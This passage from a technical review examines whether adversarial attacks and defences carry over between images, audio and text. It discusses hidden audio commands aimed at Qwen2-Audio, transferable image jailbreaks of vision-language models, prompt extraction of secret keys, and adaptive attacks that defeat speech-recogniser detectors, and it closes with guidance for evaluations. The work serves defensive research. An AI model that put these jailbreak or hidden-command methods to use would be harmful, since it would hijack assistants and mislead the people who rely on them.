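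Its finding that attacks transfer poorly also calls for caution. The transfer test used the least effective of the seven attacks, which succeeded only 10.3% of the time on VideoLLaMA2 itself. The same noise succeeded 4.6% of the time on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.6% on Qwen 3 Omni. Noise made on Qwen 3 Omni did almost as well on Qwen 2.5 Omni (3.8%) as on its own model (4.4%). We can't learn much about transfer from an attack that barely works on the surrogate. The attack that succeeded 89% of the time would have made a better test, but the researchers measured only how far its noise moved the embeddings in other encoders. The noise did move them, though less than in VideoLLaMA2's own encoder.

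*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* describes a much quieter attack on Qwen2-Audio, which passes sound through a Whisper encoder and then to a language model. The researchers used audiobook recordings to train one noise pattern per command, making the encoder's output resemble its output for a synthetic voice speaking that command. They did not use the language model's gradients. They tested each pattern on 1,000 recordings from each of three other sets and counted a success only when the decoded text matched the command.

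| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone speech, several accents | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| Harder audiobook recordings | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| One-second spoken words | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

For "Hey Qwen", common misspellings of the name also counted.

The paper describes this as strong transfer, which is accurate across speakers and recordings. But every recording went to the same model, so the result doesn't test example transfer. The noise could reach 2% of full scale, or about 655 units in 16-bit audio. *WaveGuard* called 500 units "fairly perceptible", so any claim that people wouldn't notice the noise would need a listening test first.

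Together with the embedding results, this makes a good case that the method of attacking an encoder carries over from images to sound. Both studies pushed the encoder's output towards that of a chosen target. Whether the resulting examples carry over from one model to another is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from images.

### Altered images that did not transfer

Vision-language models commonly combine an image encoder, a language model, and a *connector*, which is a small network that converts the encoder's output into something the language model can use.

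In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied images meant to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They used more than 40 open models and attacked 30 of them individually. Every image worked on the model it was made for, but almost none worked on any other. Sharing an image encoder or a language model made no difference. Images made against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on the rest.

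Some transfer did appear between very closely related models. When models had started from identical parameters and differed only in some extra training data, an image made to attack one raised the others' score for harmful compliance from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Transfer also weakened as a single model trained further. An image made after one pass through the data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30% the model scored without an attack. Nothing transferred to one model whose training included an extra initial stage for the connector. Attacking eight closely related models together brought the score near its ceiling on most of the others, but never on the model with the extra stage.

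Images altered to be misrecognised have transferred much better. The laundering attack depends on this transfer, and the images made by Jia and colleagues worked more often than not on recent commercial models. The difference is puzzling because both kinds of image are pixels with small changes or optimised patterns, and both enter through the same encoder.

Misrecognition can also fail to transfer, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. In Zhang, Jha and colleagues' tests at 16/255, images made on ImageBind always fooled a version of CLIP built on a vision transformer, and images made on that CLIP always fooled ImageBind. Images made on AudioCLIP fooled a version of CLIP built on a ResNet 92% of the time. Transfer between the two pairs was 0% or 1%. The models within each pair were also closely related, since ImageBind and AudioCLIP are each built on the kind of CLIP that their examples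 fooled. Even then, images failed on the fully trained AudioCLIP and worked only on a partly trained version that had stayed closer to CLIP. On Amazon's commercial Titan encoder, 3% of images transferred directly.

Attacking both versions of CLIP together solved most of this problem, with success rates of 100% on ImageBind and 90% on the partly trained AudioCLIP. This is the clearest difference from the behaviour-changing images, where using eight unrelated surrogates didn't help.

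Zhang, Zhang and colleagues later got different results when they tried the same older attack on the same four encoder families at half the budget. It succeeded 25–35% of the time on every pair, related or not. The smaller budget can explain why the rate for related encoders fell from 100%, but not why the rate for unrelated encoders rose from zero. Such similar rates across pairs suggest that the test itself differed, perhaps in the set of labels used. The success rate on unaltered images would settle this, but their table doesn't include it.

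### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose an explanation that distinguishes changes to a model's input (data-space attacks) from changes to its internal numbers (representation-space attacks). They argue that input changes can transfer between models, but internal changes transfer only if the two models arrange their internal numbers in the same way.

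Their simplest case has two steps. A network turns the input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), then multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = wᵀφ(x)

Now build a second network that stores the same information differently. Let Q be any invertible matrix, and set

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The second network's output is w̃ᵀφ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = wᵀφ(x), which equals the first network's output for every input x. This includes any altered input x + δ, so input changes transfer perfectly between the two networks.

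Suppose instead that the attacker adds a vector d to the internal numbers. The first network's output changes by wᵀd. The second network's output is

wᵀQ(Q⁻¹φ(x) + d) = f(x) + wᵀQd

so it changes by wᵀQd. The two effects are equal for every d only if wᵀQ = wᵀ.

Suppose there are two internal numbers, w = (1, 0), and Q rotates vectors by 90 degrees. Adding d = (1, 0) raises the first network's output by 1. In the second network, Qd = (0, 1), so the output doesn't change. A 60-degree rotation would have preserved half the effect, and a 180-degree rotation would have reversed it.

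Real networks have thousands of internal numbers, and there a random rotation destroys nearly everything. Let the attacker choose the best d of a given length for the first network, which points along w. The *transfer ratio* R, the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation or reflection, R averages zero and is equally likely to help or hurt the attacker. Its average size is

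E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

At H = 4,096, that is about 0.012, so the second network shows a little over 1% of the effect. A ratio as large as 0.1 in either direction would occur less than once in a hundred million tries.

The algebra is correct, but the set-up assumes that the two networks agree on every possible input, which guarantees that input changes transfer perfectly. Trained models agree mainly on ordinary inputs, and the question is whether they also agree on adversarial ones. Abdullah and colleagues' DeepSpeech recognisers agreed on the ordinary recordings, yet no adversarial example aimed at a chosen phrase transferred between them, even though every one was a change to the input. The simple case explains why internal changes should fail to transfer, but it gives no reason to expect that input changes will succeed.

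### The test on ten image classifiers

To check the distinction on trained networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying only the random seed. Each classifier was about 95% accurate. The researchers took 20 images of one class and looked for a single change that would make a classifier assign all of them to another chosen class. They added the change either to the pixels or to the numbers inside the network at one of four layers.

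Pixel changes and internal changes both worked on the attacked classifiers. On classifiers left out of the attack, pixel changes did as well or slightly worse, while internal changes did far worse. Internal changes at the earliest layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks have diverged less by that point. Attacking up to seven classifiers together didn't help.

This is a fair demonstration that the same goal can transfer or fail depending on where the change is made, but it is limited in two ways. The caps on the change ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest cap would be about eight times the usual 8/255, and the largest would let the attacker replace the whole picture, so good transfer from pixels would be no surprise. Internal changes were also almost certain not to transfer, because nothing makes two networks trained from different seeds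 use the same internal position for the same feature. Adding one network's numbers to another's may therefore affect unrelated features.

The language model experiments are more revealing because some internal changes did transfer. These changes were placed directly among a model's internal word vectors, again to make it comply with harmful requests. They hardly ever worked on independently developed models, but consistently worked across 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in their later training. The average cosine similarity between internal representations was above 0.9 for pairs of these versions and below 0.05 for independent models.

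A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), was above 0.99 for the related versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. This result supports the theory because CKA is unaffected by rotation. It would give the two networks in the simple case a perfect score whenever Q was a rotation, although internal changes would hardly transfer between them. Predicting transfer from similarity therefore requires a measure that is sensitive to rotation.

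### Is an image an input?

By the definition in the derivation, altering a photograph is an input change, since the attacker adds δ to x before the model does anything. The theory therefore predicts that Schaeffer and colleagues' images should transfer, but they didn't. Gupta and colleagues avoid this conflict by arguing that text is the language model's real input, while an image acts more like a disturbance of its internal numbers. In support, they report that text attacks on 16 vision-language models reached up to 100% success on models not used to develop the attack. However, the same attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model.

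If images count as internal changes, it is hard to explain why attacks that cause misrecognition transfer. The paper acknowledges that other researchers have found transferable image attacks, but those attacks used changes with visible meaning, aimed at generally toxic output, or sought a particular response rather than a single image that works for every request. It says it is unclear which of these differences matters. The same photograph is therefore an input for one purpose and more like an internal change for another. The only way to tell which was to run the attack and see whether it transferred, so the distinction, in that form, describes the results but does not predict them.

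The paper's algebra suggests that a better question, for any change, is whether the parts of the two models downstream of it respond alike. The condition wᵀQ = wᵀ means that w̃ = w, so the two networks are identical after the point where the change enters. How similar they are before that point doesn't matter.

In vision-language models that share an image encoder, training adjusts the connector and the language model, so the encoder produces identical features from the same altered image in each model. If the image works on one model and fails on another, the cause must lie in the connector or the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues' result with the extra connector stage points to the connector. So does a further experiment by Gupta and colleagues, who made changes inside the model, just after the connector, and found that these did transfer.

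In that experiment, changes made just after the connector transferred between models because the language models that followed were similar enough. The researchers found that no two models represented ordinary images alike at that point, so anyone who judged similarity there, rather than in the language models, would have wrongly predicted that the changes would fail to transfer.

The same account can also explain misrecognition. Every connector has to learn what an ordinary photograph of a dog looks like in the encoder's features, so different connectors should interpret those features similarly even if they differ on others. An attack that gives a cat the features of a dog relies on this shared interpretation, while an image made to change behaviour need not, and may depend on the quirks of one connector. This is a conjecture, and one result fits it poorly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found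 that simple outlier detectors ranked the older single-description examples among the most unusual inputs in a set, so a misrecognised image doesn't necessarily have ordinary features.

Some models have no separate connector and process images and text together in one network from the start. Rando and colleagues (2024), whom Gupta and colleagues cite, found that behaviour-changing images also transfer poorly between these models. Gupta's group suspects that these models also represent images in incompatible ways, but did not test any. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) have since reported strong transfer of such images between vision-language models in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, so the earlier failures were not due to a fixed limit of image inputs.

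In a proper test, researchers would make their forecast before trying the altered images. They could take a set of models, measure how similarly the downstream parts of each pair respond to small changes in the encoder's features, and rank the pairs by that similarity. Audio would suit this test because many audio language models have the same three parts and nobody has yet run a study on the scale of Schaeffer and colleagues'. If the account is right, sounds made to be misheard should transfer between models with related audio encoders, and sounds made to change behaviour should fail wherever the connectors differ. Torp and colleagues' uneven results on EnCLAP and ClapCap are weak evidence that a shared encoder isn't enough even for mishearing to transfer.

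## Checking whether defences carry over

It takes more evidence to show that a defence carries over than to show that an attack does, because a defence has to withstand every change an attacker may make, while an attacker needs only one that works. In experiments on images, protection often fails to carry over even from one way of altering a picture to another, which gives some idea of what to expect with other kinds of input.

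### Training against one kind of change

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, adversarially trained image classifiers against five kinds of change and tested every classifier against all five. Three kinds cap the pixel changes by their maximum, Euclidean length or sum. The fourth caps the change in the numbers that JPEG compression computes from a picture. The fifth, elastic deformation, shifts pixels along a smooth pattern, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched. They used six or seven sizes of each kind, for a total of 32 attacks.

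Training classifiers against large elastic deformations generally made them better at resisting those deformations and worse at resisting everything else. Training against Euclidean-length attacks gave slightly less protection from maximum-change attacks than the usual training against maximum-change attacks did, but more protection from every other kind.

Such comparisons depend on which sizes the researchers test, because nobody can say how many colour steps equal a shift of one pixel. Kang and colleagues therefore chose each attack's range of sizes by its effects. They wanted adversarial training at the smallest size to barely reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the attack at the largest size either to reduce accuracy substantially even after adversarial training or to confuse people. When they deliberately chose unequal ranges, two of the attacks looked stronger than in the full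 results.

Later that year, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested defences against attacks not used in training, including four new ones. The defences of the time gave little protection.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, compared 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. They scored each defence on each attack as

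100 × (accuracy of the defended classifier) / (accuracy of a classifier trained against that attack)

The best average score was 67.76. Each defence's worst score came from whichever of the 180 attacks hurt it most, and the best of these was 3.30. The accuracy in the denominator can't exceed 100%, so under its worst attack that classifier was right at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 10% for picking one of the ten labels at random.

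Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to resist. In another experiment, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst score, so an average can hide a growing weakness.

In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used 21 attacks, most of them visible effects such as fog, snow and blur. They took a classifier already trained against maximum-change attacks and trained it further against one attack at a time. Training on capped pixel changes helped against most visible effects, but training on most visible effects reduced protection against capped pixel changes. Transfer in one direction therefore does not predict transfer in the other. Across all the pairs of attacks they measured, the losses outweighed the gains.

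They also worked out, for a simplified case with two attacks, how far further training can go before it does harm. Let g be the slope of the average loss over both attacks, λ its greatest curvature, and ψ the angle between the direction that best reduces the average loss and the direction that best reduces the loss on the new attack. Moving the model's parameters a distance s towards the new attack changes the average loss by at most about

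−g · s · cos ψ + ½ · λ · s²

The first term is the benefit, which grows in proportion to s, and the second is the possible harm, which grows with the square of s. The average is sure to improve only while s is below 2g · cos ψ / λ. This safe distance is half as long when the two directions are 60 degrees apart as when they coincide, and it is zero at 90 degrees.

All these experiments kept the task and the physical form of the input the same. A speech recogniser differs from an image classifier in many more ways, so there is little reason to expect the classifier's robustness score to predict the recogniser's.

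### Image defences applied to speech

Some image defences use little compute. They round, blur or compress a picture before the classifier sees it, to try to destroy the attacker's change. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) asked whether lessons from images transfer to audio, and tried four such defences on sound. They rounded each audio sample to a multiple of a fixed step, smoothed each sample over its neighbours, halved the sampling rate and restored it, or passed the recording through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it.

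The first three defences looked excellent against attackers who ignored them. On a classifier of spoken commands, they cut an attack's success rate from 84% to between 2% and 3%, and rounding lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings only from 89.2% to 89.0%. The autoencoder did badly even in this easy test. It raised DeepSpeech's word error rate on unaltered Common Voice recordings from 27.5% to 57.6%, although a similar defence for images had worked well against attackers who did not know about it.

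*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had set out a stricter test for image defences, in which the evaluator designs an adaptive attack after the defender has fully specified the defence. If the defender then changes the defence, the evaluator has to design the attack again. Yang and colleagues applied this test to DeepSpeech, with 50 recordings from each of two collections:

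| Defence | Success of the adaptive attack | Peak of the added noise relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | −36 dB |
| Halved sampling rate | 90–92% | −21 dB |
| Median smoothing | 96–98% | −24 to −23 dB |
| Rounding to multiples of 256 | 98–100% | −11 to −9 dB |

The defences failed, as they had on images, but the attacker had to add much louder noise. At −10 dB, the noise's peak amplitude is about a third of the recording's, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that people can ignore the extra distortion.

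Some of that noise was probably unnecessary. The attack made every change a multiple of 256 so that it would survive the rounding. But a sample of 127 rounds to 0 and a sample of 129 rounds to 256, so a change of 2 units near such a boundary can become one of 256. *WaveGuard* later reported an attack that used approximate gradients against a coarser kind of rounding and needed only about 9 dB more noise than an attack on the undefended recogniser. The comparison is rough because that attack had to fool a detector. Still, a poorly designed adaptive attack can evidently make a weak defence look hard to beat.

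### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

Yang and colleagues then proposed a defence that relies on a property of speech. The recogniser transcribes the first part of a recording, say half, and then the whole recording. If the first transcript doesn't match the beginning of the second, the detector flags the recording.

Ordinary speech usually passes this check. The recogniser transcribed one sentence as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half alone as "then good bye said the raps". After an attack made the recogniser transcribe the whole recording as "this is an adversarial example", it transcribed the first half alone as "thes on adequate", so the noise produced the attacker's phrase only when the recogniser processed the full recording.

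The researchers measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher inconsistency score than a randomly chosen ordinary recording. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The detector reached 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, when it used the first half of each recording and counted wrong words. A small network trained directly to recognise adversarial recordings reached only 0.712 and 0.645 on the same datasets.

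They tried three kinds of adaptive attack. Altering only the first part of the recording worked 2% of the time, and attacking the two parts separately and joining them failed. In the third, they tried to control both the whole transcript and the transcript of the first part. When attacker and defender both used the first half, the detector's AUC fell to 0.607, or 0.518 if the detector counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. When the defender chose the length at random, the AUC recovered to 0.889, or 0.785 against an attacker who prepared for three different lengths. The paper concludes that random lengths make the defence robust.

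Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined this defence and twelve image defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They doubted the result because the attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise. An attacker with no limit could in principle turn any recording into a real recording of the target phrase, which would normally pass the test because the test is meant to accept normal speech. So if an unlimited attack fails, the problem is in how the attack searches for a solution.

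Their attack minimised

L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′_pre), t_pre)

Here f is the recogniser, x′ the altered recording, x′_pre its first part, t the target phrase and t_pre the beginning of the target phrase. The choice of t_pre matters because pushing the first part towards the beginning of the *current* full transcript, which may still be wrong, would make the two terms conflict. The attack covered the first quarter, half and three quarters of the recording at the same time, and the altered recording also worked at the lengths in between.

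This attack produced the target phrase and evaded the detector every time, even when the detector used a random length. The median peak of the added noise was 46 units in 16-bit audio, about 1 dB higher than the 41 units against the undefended recogniser.

The formula was almost the same as the one in Yang and colleagues' third attack. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an implementation problem but could not check, because the original attack code was not public. Speech may well have a consistency that ordinary adversarial noise disrupts, but an attacker who knows that the defender will check for it can make preserving it part of the attack's goal.

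### Rebuilding speech from what people hear

*WaveGuard* also describes a detector that compares two transcripts, but its second transcript comes from a processed copy of the whole recording. Against attacks that were not designed to evade it, the detector had an AUC of at least 0.91 with each of five kinds of processing.

Two of the five rebuild the recording from a description of speech. One reduces it to a *mel spectrogram*, whose frequency bands follow human hearing. This discards the timing of the individual sound waves, so the method has to estimate a new waveform. The other, linear predictive coding (LPC), describes each 25-millisecond stretch as noise passing through a filter that resembles the human vocal tract and generates new sound from that description.

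In the adaptive test, the attacker had to get the target phrase from both the recording and its processed copy. The table shows the average peak noise, in 16-bit units, when the detector's AUC had fallen to 0.5 or lower.

| Processing | Peak of the added noise | Relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45 dB |
| Filtering | 92 | −44 dB |
| Rounding | 215 | −37 dB |
| Lower sampling rate, then restored | 342 | −33 dB |
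| LPC | 2,167 | −17 dB |
| Mel spectrogram | 2,461 | −15 dB |

The paper concludes that not all lessons about image defences hold for speech, because a speech attack has to preserve the right output at every time step. This should be harder than keeping the same label before and after the processing, as an image attack must.

The table gives this explanation limited support. Every row uses the same recogniser and the same set of target phrases, so the attacker always had to control a whole sequence. Yet the attacker needed only about 1 dB more distortion against filtering, compared with 30 dB more against the mel spectrogram. If the sequence were the main source of protection, filtering should have helped as well. What the processing discards seems to matter more. Testing a recogniser that gives one label per recording would help to separate the two effects, because it would remove the sequence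 and could keep the same processing.

The two large figures also show only how much noise was enough, and a better search might succeed with less. When the researchers capped the noise at 500 units, the attack on the mel version obtained the target phrase from the *unprocessed* recording only 34% of the time, although 81 units on average were enough for that when there was no defence. The search evidently had trouble meeting both goals at once. It weighted them equally throughout, so different weights or a longer search might lower the figures.

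The attacker also didn't need perfect transcripts to defeat the detector. At the noise level in the last row, only 31% of the processed copies gave the exact target phrase. But processing also slightly changes the transcripts of ordinary speech, and the detector has to tolerate that, so small differences from the target phrase looked normal.

### Adding noise and using a vocoder

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested two other preprocessing defences, random noise and a neural vocoder, on two quite different speech recognisers. DeepSpeech 2 is recurrent and labels every frame, while Espresso is a newer transformer that produces its transcript one token at a time.

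Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input to mask the attacker's changes. For classifiers, it can provide a mathematical guarantee against changes below a certain Euclidean length. These attacks instead limit the largest change to any single input value, which the guarantee does not cover, so the protection had to be measured. The vocoder reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram, then uses a network trained on ordinary speech to generate a new waveform from it.

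The next table shows word error rates under Qin and colleagues' masked attack. A low rate in the last column means the system transcribed the phrase the attacker chose. Rates can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

| Recogniser and defence | Unaltered speech | Under attack, against the true words | Under attack, against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, none | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
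| DeepSpeech 2, noise in training and use | 14.7% | 97.0% | 86.7% |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise in training, vocoder in use | 17.0% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| The same, attacker has the vocoder too | 17.5% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| Espresso, none | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Espresso, noise in training and use | 5.6% | 98.7% | 26.4% |
| Espresso, noise in training, vocoder in use | 5.2% | 15.8% | 101.7% |

The same noise defence kept most of the attacker's phrase out of DeepSpeech 2's transcript but only about a quarter of it out of Espresso's. A defence can therefore lose much of its effect even when moved from one speech recogniser to another, which is a smaller change than moving from images to speech. The recogniser also had to be adapted to the vocoder, which raised DeepSpeech 2's error rate on ordinary speech. Training DeepSpeech 2 on speech that the vocoder had rebuilt lowered that rate from 17.0% to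 11.3%.

The fourth row shows the adaptive test, in which an attacker who could compute gradients through the vocoder still failed to obtain the phrase. However, almost none of the true transcript survived. The defence would therefore be useful for a voice-controlled lock, where the danger is a specific false command, but not for someone who needs a correct transcript.

Even the failure to obtain the phrase is weak evidence, because the attack searched for only 100 steps before a short second stage that made the noise less audible. Those 100 steps were enough against the undefended recogniser, but a search through two networks may need more. The adaptive attack in *WaveGuard* ran for 5,000 steps. Żelasko and colleagues did not run this test on Espresso because it required too much computation.

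They also tested label smoothing, a training method that discourages a model from being completely certain, which other researchers had reported as a defence for images. With a medium-sized change to the input, label smoothing cut Espresso's error rate under a multi-step attack from 58.6% to 22.6%, but raised it under a single-step attack from 22.2% to 65.3%. Tramèr and colleagues consider it a warning sign when a single-step attack finds adversarial examples that a multi-step attack misses, because the defence may only have made the gradients misleading. By that standard, the improvement under the multi-step attack may not be real protection.

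### One detector for pictures, text and speech

In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) built a detector that uses a network's internal activity instead of its input. They recorded the activity of the network's dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer, and trained a second network to tell whether an ordinary or an adversarial input had produced it.

The detector's F1 score, which is 1 if it flags every adversarial example and nothing else, was 0.960 on film reviews and 0.820 on speech. The lower score on speech is not clearly due to the move to audio, because scores also varied between image datasets. They were between 0.975 and 0.993 on handwritten digits, but between 0.727 and 0.855 on the colour pictures of CIFAR-10. The speech examples came from Carlini and Wagner's audio attack, and the detector scored lower, about 0.73, against their image attack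 on CIFAR-10. F1 scores can also look more impressive than they are, because a detector that flags everything scores 0.67 if half the inputs are adversarial.

The idea carried over, but the speech version needed a different second network because longer recordings produce longer records of activity.

Only the image versions were tested against adaptive attacks. These succeeded 99% of the time on digits and 84.1% on CIFAR-10, though the attacker had to change the images more than without the detector. The text and speech scores cover only attackers who ignore the detector.

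### Protecting one half of CLIP

CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, so it is well suited to testing whether protecting one kind of input helps protect another. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of CLIP with neither, one or both encoders adversarially trained. The versions were tested on recognising images with colour values changed by up to 2/255, and on classifying news stories with one character changed in each.

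| Adversarially trained encoders | Pictures, unaltered | Pictures, altered | News, unaltered | News, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Training CLIP's image encoder greatly improved its robustness to altered images but not to altered news text. This is unsurprising, since altered words enter through the text encoder, which the training did not change. A company that advertised a "robust CLIP" based on its image scores would mislead anyone who planned to use it on text.

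The training method did carry over. For images, it looks for the altered picture whose embedding moves furthest from the original, then adjusts the encoder to bring that embedding back. With f₀ as the original encoder, f as the one in training, S as a text and S′ as an altered version, the text version minimises

max over S′ of ‖f₀(S) − f(S′)‖²

The formula is the same as for images, but the search for S′ had to change because characters are discrete. The search tries a space at each of 50 random positions, picks the position where it does the most damage, and then tries 50 random characters there.

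It also needed a rule specific to text, which stops the search from turning one English word into another. Without this rule, the encoder learns to ignore real differences in meaning. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 74.7% before the text training to 65.5% without the rule, and fell much less with it. The researchers did not test attacks that alter a picture and its text together.

### The defences and the rule for testing them

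Several defences carried over to other kinds of input after refitting, including adversarial training, added noise and detection from a model's internal activity. Some also force the attacker to use louder noise or stop the attacker from getting an exact phrase. But none of these experiments shows that a level of protection measured on images holds for another kind of input, and it did not hold in the CLIP comparison, the most direct test.

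The evidence that the testing rule carries over is much stronger. On speech, as on images, defences that looked excellent against attackers who didn't know about them usually did far worse against attackers who did. Nafez and colleagues found the same in 2026, when attackers who knew about their Whisper defence undid much of its benefit. The main exceptions are the two speech-based kinds of processing in *WaveGuard*, which forced attackers to use much louder noise. Each of those results comes from only one search against one recogniser.

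Tramèr and colleagues still had to make some changes to apply the rule to speech. They had used untargeted attacks on the image defences, but they used a targeted one on speech because, like Carlini and Wagner, they saw little interest in attacks that only cause misspellings. They also reported the median distortion instead of a success rate, since an attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed eventually.

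An attack that a paper calls adaptive may still be too weak to test the defence properly. Almost all of the thirteen defences had come with an adaptive evaluation, and all thirteen failed. One of them combined several image classifiers and had a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Existing techniques then lowered this in stages. Tripling the step size cut it to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per picture cut it to 7%. Repeated attempts with a different standard attack cut it to zero.

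*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and scoring each input by its worst result. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the inputs, accuracy is 50% under either one alone but 0% against an attacker who can choose between them for each input.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each attack must be tuned to the defence it targets. An attack that broke a defence for images may therefore not suit the speech version of that defence.

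## Designing the test and grading a claim

Most of the decisions that determine whether a portability test is convincing come before anyone runs an attack. This order keeps the results from influencing them:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that an experiment could prove wrong. Name the method, both domains, the attacker's goal and access to the victim model, and the success rate that would count.
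2. List the parts of the method that must change in the new domain, such as the loss and the step that keeps inputs valid.
3. Fix the perturbation budget and the observer, including the exact question the observer will answer.
4. Choose several models in each domain, from different families.
5. Add two comparisons: random noise of the same size, and an established attack designed for the new domain.
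6. Change one thing at a time, as Abdullah and colleagues did with the parts of a small speech recogniser.
7. If the claim concerns a defence, attack it with full knowledge of how it works.
8. Report every combination tried, including the failures.

### Limiting the claim

The claim "the attack works on audio" is hard to disprove because one success on one recogniser seems to confirm it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* similarly argues that claims about defences tend to be either impossible to refute or trivially false unless researchers state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

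Overly broad claims are common. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences. They found that 34 (47%) included conclusions about models the researchers had not adequately tested, and only five of those discussed the problem. They recommend limiting claims to the models evaluated unless those models form a diverse and representative set.

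One model name can cover several systems. Evertz and colleagues tried 16 kinds of prompt designed to make a model reveal a secret key. The prompts worked 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the next. Compressing a model can also raise or lower the success rate. Storing each parameter in 2 bits raised it from 18% to 70% on one copy of CodeLlama but lowered it from 6% to 2% on a copy of Llama 2. A test record should therefore give the exact version, the level of compression and the date.

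The researcher should also state the claim's purpose. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish research that exposes a real security weakness from research that advances scientific understanding. A single hijacked voice assistant can be enough to expose a weakness, even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. They recommend narrow, well-defined problems for advancing scientific understanding. They acknowledge the objection that such problems can be artificial, and that the field may be right to study real, complex systems. A narrow problem is usually better for testing portability, because the researcher needs comparable results from two domains.

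### Why five models may not be five tests

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) made untargeted examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tried them on other image classifiers. They used 5,000 images and a budget of 16/255. With a standard gradient attack, the examples fooled two other convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, 49% and 41% of the time. On seven vision transformers, the rates ranged from 1% to 8%, averaging about 3%. Testing only the two convolutional networks would therefore have given a rate more than ten times as high as testing only the transformers.

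Adding models from a family that is already in the test provides little new information. Suppose the results of any two models in a family have correlation ρ. Then m models from that family are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, five models are worth about 1.2. More images would not help, because they make the estimate for each model more precise without making the models more varied.

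The choice of model family can change which attack looks best. Yu and colleagues compared two improved attacks and found that LinBP did better on all three of the other convolutional networks, while SGM did better on all seven transformers. They suggest also counting how many models each example fools and reporting the share of examples that fool every model. For speech, a reasonable minimum would be one recogniser pretrained on unlabelled audio, one trained only on transcribed speech, and one that writes a token at a time.

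### Noise and an established attack

The random noise must match the attack on every measure that defines the budget, not only on peak size. Noise shows how many errors occur without a search for weaknesses. It can also reveal a faulty attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends trying more than 10,000 random changes per input and checking that they succeed less often than the white-box attack.

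Random noise can't replace the attack, however, because an attacker deliberately searches for rare inputs that make the system fail. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Comparing a ported attack with an established one helps to explain a low success rate. Suppose an image attack ported to audio succeeds on 10% of recordings. If an established speech attack with the same access and budget succeeds on 90%, the problem is probably in the port. If the speech attack also succeeds on only 10%, the recognisers may be hard to attack at that budget.

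This comparison needs a strong established attack, and newer attacks aren't always stronger. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the older attack MI-FGSM averaged a 38.3% success rate across 13 ordinary and defended models, including the surrogate. Two later attacks, AI-FGTM and VA-I-FGSM, averaged 36.3% and 32.3%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that evaluations of attacks often have methodological flaws, and offers a continuously updated leaderboard to help researchers choose an attack.

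A ported attack also needs testing on a model known to be weak. If it fails there, its failure on a stronger model is little evidence that the stronger model is robust. Increasing the attack's budget should never lower its success rate, and removing the limit should raise the rate to 100%. Such checks matter even in simple settings. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes many over-optimistic early robustness claims largely to faulty evaluation, even though those studies used fairly simple models and datasets.

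### How often chance hits the target

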